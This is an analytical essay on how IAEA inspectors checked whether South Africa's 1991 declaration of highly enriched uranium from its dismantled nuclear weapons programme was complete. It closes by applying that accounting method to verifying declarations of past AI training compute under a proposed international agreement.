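South Africa had good reasons to burn the papers. Complete manufacturing records for a bomb that needs no test would be extremely valuable to another country or a terrorist group, and South Africa was about to change governments. The IAEA was not a safe place for them either. Kelley himself says it had a "primitive sense of security". When inspectors found weapon drawings in Libya in 2004, the Director General first wanted them destroyed on the spot, then realised they were legal evidence and gave them to a nuclear-weapon state. South Africa would probably have refused to hand over its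 papers in this way in 1993, as it was unwilling to let outsiders keep even a copy.

The IAEA could have sealed the archive and left it in South Africa. Inspectors did something similar in Iraq in 2003, when a French-led team copied trading companies' hard drives and left a duplicate with the Iraqis in a sealed container. South Africa already held hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium under IAEA seals, and the uranium was much harder to replace than drawings for a simple gun. But inspectors can reweigh uranium after someone breaks a seal, while a drawing may have been copied without leaving a trace.

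But most of what a later investigator would need was not a design secret. Part numbers, completion dates and the weight of HEU in each transfer would have been enough to repeat the count of the weapons and the audit of their uranium. Separating these from the drawings would have taken work, but Kelley reports that South African staff rewrote a number of other technical documents without the classified parts, to preserve the knowledge for commercial use. Nobody did this for the build records. Perricos and Thorstensen took many notes in the vault, and Blix had the notes put in his safe. They apparently passed from one Director General to the next, and Perricos did not know what had become of them.

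## Limits on access and disputes over completeness

The inspectors had no legal right to see most of what they saw at Circle and Vastrap in 1993. South Africa's safeguards agreement covered its uranium, and the government invited them to inspect the rest of the weapons programme. It kept three subjects closed: its foreign suppliers, the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the weapons, and the shipping papers for uranium it had bought abroad. Several later doubts about South Africa's honesty concern these subjects.

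### The agreement and the invitation

By September 1993 the IAEA had sent 22 inspection missions to South Africa under the safeguards agreement and inspected individual sites more than 150 times. The government had to let inspectors into its declared plants to check the material. If the IAEA thought a declaration incomplete, it could in theory also demand a "special inspection" elsewhere. Kelley thinks the agency has lost this right through disuse. He counts two minor exceptions in about fifty years, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and explains that such a demand could provoke a major crisis with the state concerned.

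The weapons visits of 1993 were not inspections in the legal sense. Kelley describes them as an early case of what people later called a transparency visit, in which a state voluntarily admits inspectors to places it could keep closed. The IAEA said it based its work on its rights under the safeguards agreement as well as on South Africa's policy of "full transparency". Each description fits part of the work, because the IAEA had a legal interest in whether all the HEU had come back from Circle, but nobody could have required Armscor to show its build records or fill in a test shaft.

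In its invitation, as Kelley quotes it, South Africa promised access "to any location or facility associated with the former nuclear weapons programme". The government would decide case by case on requests to visit anywhere else. It could have refused, but Kelley writes that it granted every request. In autumn 1993 the IAEA's General Conference asked South Africa to continue its policy of transparency, but the member states could not require it to.

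Without the invitation, the inspectors could still have weighed the ingots at Pelindaba, but they would have had no right to search Circle or question its engineers, because Circle had sent away its last HEU before the agreement took effect. Even accounting for the uranium depended partly on the AEC's goodwill, since it could lawfully have thrown away most of the Y plant's records before anyone asked for them.

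### Imports without shipping papers

The AEC had refused to hand over the shipping papers in 1992, before any invitation. It gave the team information on the natural, depleted and low enriched uranium it had bought outside safeguards, but kept the sellers' names secret. The inspectors could compare the AEC's import figures with its other records, but not with anything the sellers had written.

For natural uranium this made little difference, because South Africa mined plenty of its own. Anyone who wanted 19 tonnes of unrecorded feed for an extra core could have taken it from the domestic supply. In 1992 the IAEA team visited a works near Johannesburg that made yellowcake, an impure uranium oxide, from gold-mine slurry. Full safeguards do not apply at the earliest stages of processing, so South Africa did not have to list the works or its uranium in the initial report.

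The sellers' papers would have been most useful for the Y plant's first years. The plant used some imported natural uranium until 1979, so the papers could have given the inspectors an independent check on its feed during the period for which they had no electricity data.

An undisclosed import of LEU would have been much more serious. Suppose the AEC had secretly bought 1.9 tonnes of 3% LEU, fed it into the Y plant and discharged tails at the usual 0.456%. It would have obtained one 55 kg core of 90% HEU, containing 49.5 kg of U-235. An auditor who measured the tails perfectly but assumed that they came from natural uranium would calculate

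(0.00711 − 0.00456) × 1,880 kg = about 5 kg of U-235 in the product

The other 45 kg would have arrived with the LEU, so the auditor would not know it was missing. Better measurements of the tails assay would have solved most of the other problems with the balance, but they would not have helped with this one.

The main protection was the team's analysis of samples, which showed no sign of imported LEU in the feed. But 1,880 kg of tails would fill only about three of the plant's 600 or so cylinders. A random sample of 60 cylinders would have had a 27% chance of including at least one of the three. The AEC could also have hidden three cylinders quite easily.

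There is no evidence that the AEC made such a purchase. Its records supported its account of the LEU it had bought in 1981, and it declared the remainder in its initial report. But the AEC was asking the inspectors to trust it on the one part of the feed account where a small lie could have hidden enough material for a bomb.

### Foreign suppliers

South Africa and the IAEA agreed on the other two limits before the weapons visits began. Inspectors could not investigate foreign sources of materials, equipment, documents, computer codes or expertise. Kelley explains that South Africa had been under sanctions, including a United Nations arms embargo from 1977, and that disclosure could have led to prosecution of people and companies still in the country. He considers the limit reasonable and says it did not prevent the team from reaching its conclusions. He adds that people occasionally broke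 it in private conversation, so the inspectors probably knew more about the suppliers than they could officially ask about.

Most of the secrets this limit protected were embarrassing but had no bearing on the uranium account, because a lathe or a computer code bought in breach of the embargo contains no HEU. Only a purchase of HEU itself would have affected the account. A foreign core would never have passed through the Y plant, so the plant's records could not have revealed it. None of the main critics alleged such a purchase, and it is hard to see why anyone would have sold a core to a country that could make its own, but the inspectors had agreed not to ask whether it had happened.

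Foreign technology could also have helped South Africa to build a second enrichment plant. The AEC had been developing gas centrifuges but said it had abandoned the work in 1991. The IAEA team saw rotors, test stands and the hall where the AEC had planned to install a cascade of 48 machines. That cascade would have been far too small to matter. At five SWU per machine per year, a plausible figure for an early design, it would have needed more than 36 years to enrich enough uranium for one core.

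Kelley is more worried about what South Africa may have sold. He thinks the centrifuge magnets that Circle was making in 1993 may have gone to the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who supplied enrichment technology to Iran and Libya. The agreed limit covered only South Africa's purchases, but inspectors who could not investigate foreign partners were less likely to find out about purchases or sales. If Kelley's suspicion is right, the limit may have helped to conceal an ongoing trade, which is much worse than an old breach of sanctions.

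### Missiles for more than seven warheads

The inspectors also could not examine the military delivery systems or ask about them. South Africa had only recently stopped fighting in Angola and did not want to reveal its conventional strength. It separately invited American teams to deal with its missiles. According to Kelley, pits at Somchem where engineers had cast large rocket motors were partly filled with concrete around 1994, so that the plant could make only small motors. No international body inspects missiles, so nobody outside the two governments checked this work.

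A missile without its warhead contains no HEU, so the limit on access could not directly hide uranium. But it deprived the inspectors of a way to check the number of weapons. South Africa designed its warhead to fit either a glide bomb or a missile, so orders for missiles and bomb casings would have shown how many warheads the planners expected to have.

The journalist Al Venter claimed in a book that South Africa intended to acquire 39 two-stage missiles, 30 of them on mobile launchers. The government said it had limited itself to seven warheads. Dixon reports that in March 1993 the ANC had already demanded "proof and guarantees" that the missile programmes had no nuclear component.

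South Africa could not have had hidden warheads for all 39 missiles. At 55 kg of HEU each, 39 gun-type warheads would have needed 2,145 kg, more than twice Albright's estimate of the Y plant's total output. Implosion warheads using half as much HEU would have needed about 1,070 kg, which still exceeds that estimate.

Venter's number would make more sense as a plan for the 1990s. With the HEU from its seven cores and another eleven years of production at about 62 kg a year, South Africa could have made 39 implosion warheads. Such a plan would fit Armscor's new laboratories for implosion work, but not the official account that the programme would stop at seven. The missiles may instead have been for conventional warheads, or Venter's number may be wrong. Harris lists Armscor's plans for missile warheads among the questions that South Africa has never properly answered. The limit on delivery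 systems probably hid the government's intentions more than it hid any weapons.

### What the ANC suspected

American intelligence officers were also unsure how to interpret de Klerk's speech. The next day, the CIA's *South Africa* (1993) described his announcement as apparently "a good-faith effort to come clean". On 29 March, a second CIA bulletin, also titled *South Africa* (1993), reported concerns that discrepancies in the accounts might mean South Africa was trying to keep a secret nuclear capability.

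The second bulletin noted that South Africa had to declare all the material in the country when it joined the NPT, but "it may not have listed all it ever produced". If the Y plant had made more HEU than South Africa declared, the government might still have been hiding the extra HEU, or it might have sent it abroad or used it in a test before 1991. In the last two cases, the initial report could have been complete. The U-235 balance could not distinguish between these possibilities, since the HEU would be missing from the account in all of them.

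The ANC suspected that the government was still hiding uranium or weapons. Renfrew Christie, a Cape Town academic who had gone to prison for passing nuclear secrets to the ANC, told the *Guardian* that South Africa had also developed nuclear artillery shells. This is unlikely, because the 55 kg of HEU in a South African core would form a solid ball about 18 cm across, too wide for the 15.5 cm bore of the army's main long-range gun. A longer, thinner core would have needed even more uranium. An implosion shell could have used less, but South Africa had not yet built an implosion weapon of any size.

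The best reply to the ANC's general charge is that the ANC took power in 1994. It then controlled the AEC and Armscor and had strong reason to expose any secret stockpile left by the apartheid government. In *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, a collection of declassified documents, Jeffrey Richelson (2006) wrote that no evidence of a deceptive declaration had emerged since the change of government.

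This is persuasive but not conclusive. The previous government had shredded the archive, and Harris reports that programme officials still felt bound by their promises of secrecy. He also notes that South Africa gained considerable "moral capital" from disarming, so the new government had something to lose by reopening the matter. Even so, a stock of HEU hidden in South Africa would have needed a secure store and guards, one of whom would probably have talked over the years. HEU that had left the country before 1994 would have been much easier to keep secret.

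### "Nuclear Case Closed?"

*South Africa: Nuclear Case Closed?*, a US State Department memorandum of December 1993, mentions the possibility that South Africa had sent HEU abroad. The department's intelligence bureau, which wrote the memorandum, had been arguing with the CIA about South Africa's declaration for almost two years.

Richelson traces the argument through the bureau's memos. In March 1992 the bureau discussed a CIA assessment that apparently cast doubt on whether South Africa had declared all its HEU. The bureau was less suspicious. It pointed out that South Africa reportedly kept poor operating records, and it wanted to wait for more information. That August it added a dissenting footnote to a draft paper by the intelligence community's Nonproliferation Center. In September it complained that the center had cut part of the footnote's argument that the evidence was open to different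 interpretations, and it asked for more discussion of how much HEU South Africa might have made. The IAEA published its finding of "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete in the same month.

In December 1992 the bureau thought it a remote possibility that South Africa was hiding HEU underground. If any undeclared HEU existed, it thought South Africa had more likely transferred it to another country. The memorandum a year later returned to this idea and to the continuing controversy over the inventory. Richelson dates that memorandum to 19 December 1993, while the South African History Archive's *INR, South Africa* (1993), a catalogue entry for the same document, gives 12 November. The IAEA had announced before either date that the uranium account was consistent, so its announcement had not ended the argument in Washington.

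The memorandum is probably less damning than its title suggests. It came from the less suspicious side of the argument, and Kelley even cites it to support his statement that the IAEA was satisfied with South Africa's declaration. The department released it with passages removed. The Americans also had little inside knowledge of the programme. Richelson notes that a 1983 CIA report contained no direct intelligence on weapons work after August 1977. This lack of intelligence weakens the CIA's suspicions, but it also makes the American failure to find a hidden stockpile less reassuring.

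A transfer abroad is hard to disprove. It would explain both a shortfall in the uranium account and why the ANC found nothing after 1994. But the AEC told the inspectors that it had reported all its nuclear material exports except yellowcake to the IAEA. The documents Richelson describes do not identify a recipient. Israel would be the obvious candidate, but most analysts believe it built its weapons mainly with plutonium. The best argument against a transfer is that there may have been no shortfall, since the IAEA had greatly reduced the discrepancy by September 1993, although outsiders cannot check how it did so.

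### The flash of September 1979

If South Africa set off a bomb in 1979, the explosion used up some of its HEU, which was therefore neither hidden nor sold. On 22 September that year, a Vela satellite, one of a series built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash. Richelson writes that such a flash had accompanied a nuclear test in more than forty earlier cases. A presidential panel nevertheless concluded that something had probably hit the satellite. The Defense Intelligence Agency, a panel working for the Director of Central Intelligence and analysts at several nuclear laboratories disagreed.

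The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* (1990) reported that, according to declassified CIA documents, South Africa had "almost certainly" tested a small bomb in the atmosphere. This claim needs some caution because the main study by the American intelligence agencies, from December 1979, assumed at the National Security Council's request that the flash was a nuclear explosion. It then considered who might have been responsible, chiefly South Africa, Israel or both together. The study is therefore not evidence that there was an explosion. By December 1992, the State Department's bureau was arguing that if the flash was a test, South Africa was probably not responsible.

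The Nuclear Museum thinks the flash detected by a US Vela satellite in 1979 was probably a nuclear test on a ship near the Prince Edward and Marion Islands. Since South Africa did not yet have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, the museum considers a joint test with Israel most likely. De Klerk denied that South Africa had ever carried out a secret test.

A joint test of an Israeli device would have used no South African HEU, so it would make de Klerk's account of foreign cooperation false without affecting the uranium balance. A test of a South African core would have used up about 44 kg of U-235, assuming the same size and enrichment as the first declared core. That is around half the gap Cochran inferred in the U-235 balance but only a twelfth of the margin of error, so inspectors could not tell from the balance whether such a test had happened.

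The Y plant's production records for 1978 and 1979 are therefore still the best evidence against a South African core. The inspectors had to check them without electricity data or the sellers' papers.

### Israel, tritium and the Jericho missile

South Africa's nuclear dealings with Israel started long before the Y plant. According to a 1981 CIA article that Richelson describes, Israel bought ten tons of South African uranium in 1963. The sale did not affect the HEU account, because South Africa could not yet enrich uranium.

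The tritium that South Africa bought would not have affected the account either. The IAEA learned that the AEC received some in 1977, removed a small sample to check its quality and stored the rest until 1987, when it began using the tritium to make light sources for sale. The AEC told the inspectors that it had used none of the tritium in its research on boosting weapons. The agreed limits kept the inspectors from asking who had supplied it, though Albright's sources named Israel.

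De Klerk's office had defended the purchases by pointing out that tritium has many commercial uses. The AEC more likely obtained this tritium for weapons research and found a commercial use for it later. A company that wanted it for making lights would probably not have stored it for a decade, because tritium has a half-life of about twelve years and more than 40% of it would have decayed in that time.

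The most striking evidence about Israel came out after the inspections. In a March 1975 memorandum, Lieutenant-General Raymond Armstrong (1975), South Africa's chief of defence staff, argued for a nuclear deterrent. *Israel and the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2004) reports that he recommended buying Israeli Jericho missiles with nuclear warheads. Liberman argues that the memorandum corroborates earlier interviews about an Israeli offer to sell the missiles, and makes it more believable that Israel offered warheads too.

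The two countries' defence ministers, P. W. Botha and Shimon Peres, signed a secret agreement soon afterwards. The South African History Archive (2010) dates it to 30 March and says it concerned military ties and included a clause that kept its "very existence" secret. The Wilson Center's *Israel-South Africa Agreement (ISSA)* (1975) dates it to 3 April and says it covered cooperation on nuclear issues.

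If Israel had delivered nuclear warheads, the inspectors' work on the Y plant would not have detected them. But the offer does not prove a sale, and South Africa's later behaviour makes one very unlikely. A government that already had Israeli warheads would have had little reason to spend the next fourteen years building large gun-type bombs, or to tolerate Armscor's long delay in making them safe to carry.

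### What the archives changed

The South African History Archive made the Armstrong memorandum public through freedom-of-information requests. Harris, Sello Hatang and Liberman described this work in *Unveiling South Africa's Nuclear Past* (2004). The released documents are useful for checking what South Africa said in 1993, because the officials who briefed the inspectors did not select these documents.

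This evidence seriously weakens De Klerk's denial of foreign cooperation. His words may have been defensible if he meant only that no other country had helped to design the bomb, but he left out a great deal. The memorandum also makes Stumpf's account of a peaceful programme until about 1977 harder to accept, since the country's top military planner was asking for nuclear missiles two years earlier. Stumpf could reply that Armstrong did not speak for the scientists at the Atomic Energy Board. The IAEA's date of 1974 for the change of aim now seems more plausible than Stumpf's.

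Other evidence supports South Africa's declarations. In 1978 American analysts used satellite photographs to estimate that the second shaft at Vastrap was between 169 and 227 metres deep. It was drilled to 216 metres. South Africa had no control over the estimate, which stayed secret for many years.

South Africa decided in 1989 to give up its weapons but did not join the NPT until July 1991, which left it plenty of time to hide something. For *Disarming Apartheid* (2024), Robin Möser interviewed de Klerk and found political reasons for the delay, which MacKinnon summarises in a review. The government feared a backlash from white conservatives. It also wanted neighbouring states to join first so that it could present its own accession as a victory, and the United States and the Soviet Union jointly pressed those states to join. These reasons mean that the delay itself is not suspicious, though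 they do not prove that nobody hid any uranium.

Möser has since written about South Africa's foreign nuclear network, a subject the inspectors had to avoid. The Saltzman Institute (2025) lists a review of his article, which covers 1953 to 1976. That period ends before the Y plant made any HEU, so the suppliers of the later weapons programme still need similar study.

Much of the record remains closed. Researchers who want secret files from the Defence Force have to apply for declassification, pay a fee and often wait for months. After nine weeks of archival research in 2016 and 2017, Möser wrote for the Wilson Center that many questions remained about the programme's scope and the decisions that ended it.

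The archives have been much more useful for checking the program's political history than its uranium inventory. Harris's essay lists ten unanswered questions, from the purpose of the early research to the safety of the workers, and none of them is whether any HEU is missing. Historians could not easily answer that question anyway, because they would need the Y plant's logs and South Africa's disclosures to the IAEA, which, as Harris points out, neither the apartheid government nor its successor published.

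## From the 1993 finding to the 2010 conclusion

Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA team, told PNNL that "South Africa finished in 1993". Yet the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2010 was the first to include the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities.

Part of the delay came from unfinished work. The uranium balance of the Z plant stayed unresolved until about 1995, and inspectors kept checking former weapons equipment until 2004. But the main reason is that the two findings differ in scope. In 1993 the IAEA judged whether South Africa's 1991 list of HEU was complete. The broader conclusion is a yearly judgement about all the nuclear material in a country, and the IAEA draws it only where a state has given it extra legal powers. No state could have granted those powers in 1993, because the model agreement that contains them dates from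 1997.

### The Z plant discrepancy

When the IAEA accepted the Y plant's figures in September 1993, the Z plant's U-235 balance still had an unexplained gap. Baeckmann and colleagues described in 1995 how the team closed it. Inspectors reconstructed the plant's operation day by day, from its start-up to the inventory of September 1991, and compared the AEC's operating records with its accounting records. For one period, the operating records showed far more U-235 going into the tails store.

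The accountants had used incorrect nominal values, which are assumed rather than measured. Samples of the stored tails supported the operating records. Correcting the books removed most of the gap. The team also corrected some minor errors and omissions in the initial report, then called the balance satisfactory.

At a plant of this size, a tiny error in the assumed tails assay adds up quickly. The Z plant's design capacity was about 300,000 SWU a year, at least twenty times the Y plant's. At that rate, making 3.25% LEU with 0.3% tails, it would have discharged about 480 tonnes of tails a year. If the accountants had underestimated the assay by just 0.01 percentage points, they would have missed 48 kg of U-235 in a year, about as much as a bomb core contained.

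The gap also mattered for the HEU, because the Y plant could have used the Z plant's LEU as feed. A 55 kg core would have required about 1.9 tonnes of LEU, which the Z plant could produce in only nine days at full capacity. Removing that much would have left the Z plant's account short by about 63 kg of U-235. Baeckmann and colleagues do not say how large the gap was after the corrections, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was smaller than that. The opportunity to feed the Y plant this way lasted only about fifteen months, though.

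The Z plant's missing U-235 really was in the tails, where the AEC had always said the Y plant's missing U-235 was. That makes the AEC's explanation for the Y plant a little more believable. But Baeckmann and colleagues give a different reason for the improvement in the Y plant's balance. They write that the team reduced the discrepancy by re-examining the records, in particular those of HEU recovered after the plant closed, which the IAEA's 1993 report doesn't mention. Their account is consistent with Albright's total, which is roughly 70 kg of HEU higher than South Africa's 1991 figure.

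Kelley cites the 1995 article when he dates the official completion of the work to that year. The article is more cautious. It finds no reason to think the original inventory was incomplete, but says some uncertainty always remains when a large nuclear programme comes under safeguards. Hans Blix had already made the same point when South Africa's foreign minister gave him a ploughshare made from non-nuclear parts of one of the weapons. In the IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister*, he said his inspectors had chosen their wording to reflect the "impossibility" of categorical statements in this kind of work.

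### From correctness to completeness

Before the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly checked that declared material was where a state said it was. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) describes how Iraq had hidden a weapons programme partly next to its inspected facilities. In North Korea, inspectors had begun to investigate whether a declaration left anything out, and in South Africa they could then do so with the government's cooperation. One participant in the PNNL conversations recalls a long discussion in Blix's office about whether a correct declaration was automatically complete. The staff decided it was not, and "correctness and completeness" became the IAEA's standard phrase.

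The South African case also showed how much inspectors depended on voluntary cooperation, such as access to the AEC's old logs and the invitation to Circle. Perricos remembers a letter promising access "anytime, anyplace to anyone", but the standing invitation that the IAEA described in 1993 was narrower. A later government could have withdrawn the invitation, whatever its scope.

The Additional Protocol makes some of this voluntary cooperation a legal duty. A comprehensive safeguards agreement requires a state to report its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. An Additional Protocol also requires the state to report its uranium mines, its enrichment research even without uranium, its manufacture of centrifuge rotors, its exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and the use of each building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places to resolve questions, usually at 24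 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country.

South Africa's protocol took effect in 2002. If it had applied ten years earlier, the AEC would probably have had to describe Building 5000, although it might have argued that the building lay outside the Pelindaba site. In 1992 the IAEA placed it on the south-western part of the site, while Baeckmann and colleagues put it just outside the security fence. The protocol would have been less useful at Vastrap, because environmental samples can't reveal a test shaft where nobody has used nuclear material. The protocol also doesn't require a state to keep its plant records for longer, so if a new member had thrown away its old logs, inspectors could still be unable to reconstruct what its enrichment plant had made.

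### The mission of 2004 and the conclusion of 2010

After 1993, inspectors visited South African factories to check that machine tools and presses from Circle were still being used for peaceful work. In 2004 the IAEA sent a special mission back to the programme's main sites. The mission also visited Pretoria Metal Pressings, a company next to Advena that had never belonged to the programme but had taken over some of its equipment and staff. The inspectors examined the equipment again and interviewed employees. Kelley reports that they saw no nuclear activity at any of the sites capable of supporting a new programme.

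The IAEA then ended the special monitoring, which used up resources and had never been required by the safeguards agreement. This was sensible because a government that wanted to rebuild gun-type weapons could have bought other machine tools, so watching the old ones gave little protection. The regular inspections of the HEU, which mattered much more, continued.

South Africa first received the broader conclusion in the IAEA's statement for 2010, in a group of 58 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. According to the statement, which the Belfer Center quotes, the IAEA had found no indication that declared nuclear material had been diverted or that there were undeclared nuclear material or activities. It therefore concluded that all nuclear material in those states remained in peaceful activities. For states without an Additional Protocol,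 the IAEA limits its conclusion to declared material.

Like the 1992 report, the 2010 conclusion relies on a search that found nothing. It also applies to one year at a time, and only to material in the country, so it would have been correct even if South Africa had secretly sent a bomb core abroad in 1985. It therefore does little to resolve doubts about the Y plant's records. It is much better evidence against a hidden stockpile or a revived programme, since inspectors had been visiting the country for almost twenty years by 2010.

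It is less clear why the IAEA needed eight years after the protocol took effect to reach its conclusion. It had to check the new declarations against everything else it knew about the country, which was probably slow for a state with mines, power reactors and two former enrichment plants. The waste at Pelindaba cannot have been the reason, because inspectors were still working on some of it until 2012, two years after the conclusion.

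Kelley calls the waste drums and contaminated filters an accounting problem, not a sign that the weapons programme might re-emerge. The amounts could still matter to the accounting, since 5,000 drums averaging 10 grams of U-235 each would hold 50 kg, as much as one core. But anyone who wanted to use it in a bomb would have to extract it from thousands of drums of scrap.

According to Albright, the measurements increased South Africa's declared stock by a relatively small amount, though he gives no figure. Before 1991 the AEC and Armscor had written off about 10 kg of HEU as lost in processing, and he thinks some of this may have been found in the drums.

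### What became of the HEU

South Africa could keep its HEU because a state that complies with its safeguards agreement may hold even weapon-grade uranium. Kelley notes that pressure from other governments, not an IAEA rule, forced Libya to give up its nuclear material.

Much of the bomb material became reactor fuel. Safari-1 went back to 90% enriched fuel in 1994 and used it until 2009, when the reactor completed its conversion to LEU. Its operators also irradiated targets of 45% HEU to make molybdenum-99, which decays into the isotope that hospitals use most often for diagnostic scans. In the late 2000s, when other reactors were shut for repairs, Safari-1 met up to about a quarter of world demand for molybdenum-99. South African officials had argued for converting the reactor's fuel to LEU to save the HEU for isotope production.

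Albright estimated in 2015 what was left. The masses in the table are those before irradiation.

| Enrichment | Stock in the early 1990s | Estimated state at the end of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 354 kg | 129 kg fresh, 225 kg irradiated as fuel |
| About 80% | 124 kg | 90 to 124 kg fresh |
| About 45% | 336 kg | Up to 76 kg fresh, 260 to 390 kg irradiated in fuel and targets |

The total could be slightly higher because the operators may have diluted some of the 80% material to make more 45% material. After subtracting about 90 kg of U-235 that had fissioned in the reactor, and allowing for other uncertainties, Albright estimated the whole stock at 700 to 750 kg.

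Albright calculated the amount of HEU used as fuel from the reactor's energy output. From 1994 to 2009, Safari-1 produced about 72,900 megawatt-days of heat. At 1.25 grams of U-235 per megawatt-day, it consumed 91 kg. The reactor consumed about 45% of the fuel's U-235 before operators removed it, so the fuel must have started with about 202 kg, the amount in 225 kg of 90% HEU. This calculation is fairly solid, but the figure for the targets is much rougher because Albright had to guess how much the operators used each year. His text gives 15 to 20 kg a year for the busiest period, but his calculation uses 15 to 25 kg, which raises the upper limit by 30 kg.

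The 220 to 250 kg of fresh HEU enriched to 80 or 90% would be enough for four of South Africa's old gun-type cores, or seven to eight of the IAEA's significant quantities. BusinessTech reports that the material is locked in a former silver vault at Pelindaba. The article links to a March 2015 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation. According to the investigation's headline, South Africa had rebuffed repeated US demands to give up the material.

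Theft is the obvious worry, and armed intruders did get into the Pelindaba site in November 2007. The IAEA sent experts, who found no evidence that the sensitive nuclear areas had been in danger but recommended better security training and equipment (IAEA 2008).

The United States has recovered some HEU, but none of it came from the weapons. *Return of SAFARI-1 US origin HEU Fuel (Spent) to Savannah River* (Du Bruyn, Herselman and Tillwick, 2011) describes a shipment of old American fuel containing 6.3 kg of U-235, which arrived in August 2011. An American official expected 770 more spent fuel elements, probably most of those made from South African HEU, to follow in 2012 and 2013, but they had not left by late 2014. Albright suggested that South Africa could sell its fresh HEU to the United States or France, or barter it for LEU.

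South Africa does not take part in the arrangement under which some countries publish their civil HEU holdings, so outsiders rely on estimates, and Albright's is now twelve years old. In January 2023 Kelley still wrote of hundreds of kilograms that South Africa had been allowed to keep, but he gave no new figure. The present stock of bomb-usable metal would be smaller than Albright's estimate if the operators have diluted, irradiated or shipped any fresh HEU since 2014.

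### The missing files

The IAEA kept the records of its 1993 visits to itself because outsiders had largely directed the inspections in Iraq, and it wanted sole control of the South African work. The team leader collected the reports and photographs, and the Department of Safeguards locked them away. Over the following years offices moved and people retired. By 2004, the year of the return mission, staff could find almost none of the detailed records. According to Kelley, some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them a year later.

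One of the lost papers was a sales brochure from Advena that advertised a milling machine with a drawing of a complicated sample part. According to Kelley, the part was a design for setting off the explosives around an implosion weapon, though the brochure did not label it as one. Readers cannot check his account against the lost brochure.

Without the burned build records or the notes that Perricos and his colleague made from them, nobody can repeat the check on the number of weapons. The inspectors have all retired, and many have died.

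The uranium account may be easier to recheck. South Africa did not let the Y plant's original logs leave the country, so they may still be at Pelindaba, and the IAEA received copies of some. A new team could use the logs to estimate the plant's capacity again. If the tails are still in storage, the team could also measure them properly, which would remove the largest error in the U-235 balance.

But it could no longer measure all the HEU in the form South Africa declared in 1991. Nearly half of the material assigned to the weapons programme has since been through a reactor, which fissioned some of its U-235 and turned some into U-236. For that material, the new team would have to trust the measurements inspectors made before it went into the reactor.

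## Applying the method to past AI training

No international agreement yet requires anyone to declare the AI models they have already trained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the proposals for one as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. A government or company that joined such an agreement would probably have to file something like South Africa's initial report, listing every large model it had already trained. Inspectors would then have to judge whether the list was complete, perhaps years after the training and without having observed any of it.

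Mauricio Baker compared nuclear and AI inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). In both, the rules have to cover companies as well as governments, and the inspected party has secrets to protect and may have a state's resources for cheating. Inspectors also have to account for a country's entire stock of something with both civilian and military uses. Baker expected governments to tolerate less intrusion under an AI treaty than under a nuclear one, because AI security was still a fairly low priority for them.

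### What the list would have to include

A modern AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a set of sometimes trillions of numbers. A training run adjusts the weights step by step until the model's output fits its training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The chips run below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Their utilisation is the fraction of peak speed they reach.

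The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including later fine-tuning. It would ban new runs above 10^24 operations and require inspectors to approve any above 10^22.

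By one count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations as of mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so no treaty could stop people from using them. The draft treaty instead limits further training of an older model to 10^23 operations.

An undeclared older model would weaken those limits. A government that had secretly trained a model with 10^26 operations could keep improving it in runs of fewer than 10^22 operations, which nobody would monitor, and would start far ahead of anyone who had obeyed the rules from the beginning.

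A training run is also harder to define than a bomb core. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous run's final weights. A useful declaration would therefore have to give the total amount of training that led to each model.

### The compute balance

Inspectors could begin with the chips, as the IAEA began with the uranium. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this compute accounting. In its simplest form,

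N × t × s × u = D + O + M

N is the number of chips, t the time they were in service, s their peak speed and u their average utilisation. The left side is therefore the number of operations the chips performed. D is the training the owner has declared. O is everything else the owner says the chips did, such as answering customers' questions or running experiments. M is the unexplained remainder.

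As an illustration, take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. In a year at 40% utilisation they perform

100,000 × 3.15 × 10^7 s × 10^15 × 0.4 = about 1.3 × 10^27 operations

Suppose the owner declares 5 × 10^26 operations of training and 7 × 10^26 of other use. That leaves only about 6 × 10^25 unaccounted for. But if average utilisation was really 45%, the chips performed another 1.6 × 10^26 operations, enough for an undeclared training run of 10^26. A small error in the utilisation estimate can change the total by more than the whole gap, as a small error in the tails assay could in the uranium account.

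| Undeclared run, in operations | Time on all 100,000 chips at 40% | Chips needed for a full year | Error in utilisation that would hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29 days | about 7,900 | 3.2 percentage points |
| 10^25 | 3 days | about 790 | 0.32 points |
| 10^24 | 7 hours | about 80 | 0.03 points |

Few owners could reconstruct their chips' average utilisation last year to within three percentage points, and probably none could do it to within 0.03. Baker and colleagues write that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later, so a chip may perform many more operations than training the model requires.

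Even a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Scher and colleagues put the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, but the chip can do about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Under their draft, the total is the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An inspector who did not know which format an old run used could be wrong by a factor of two.

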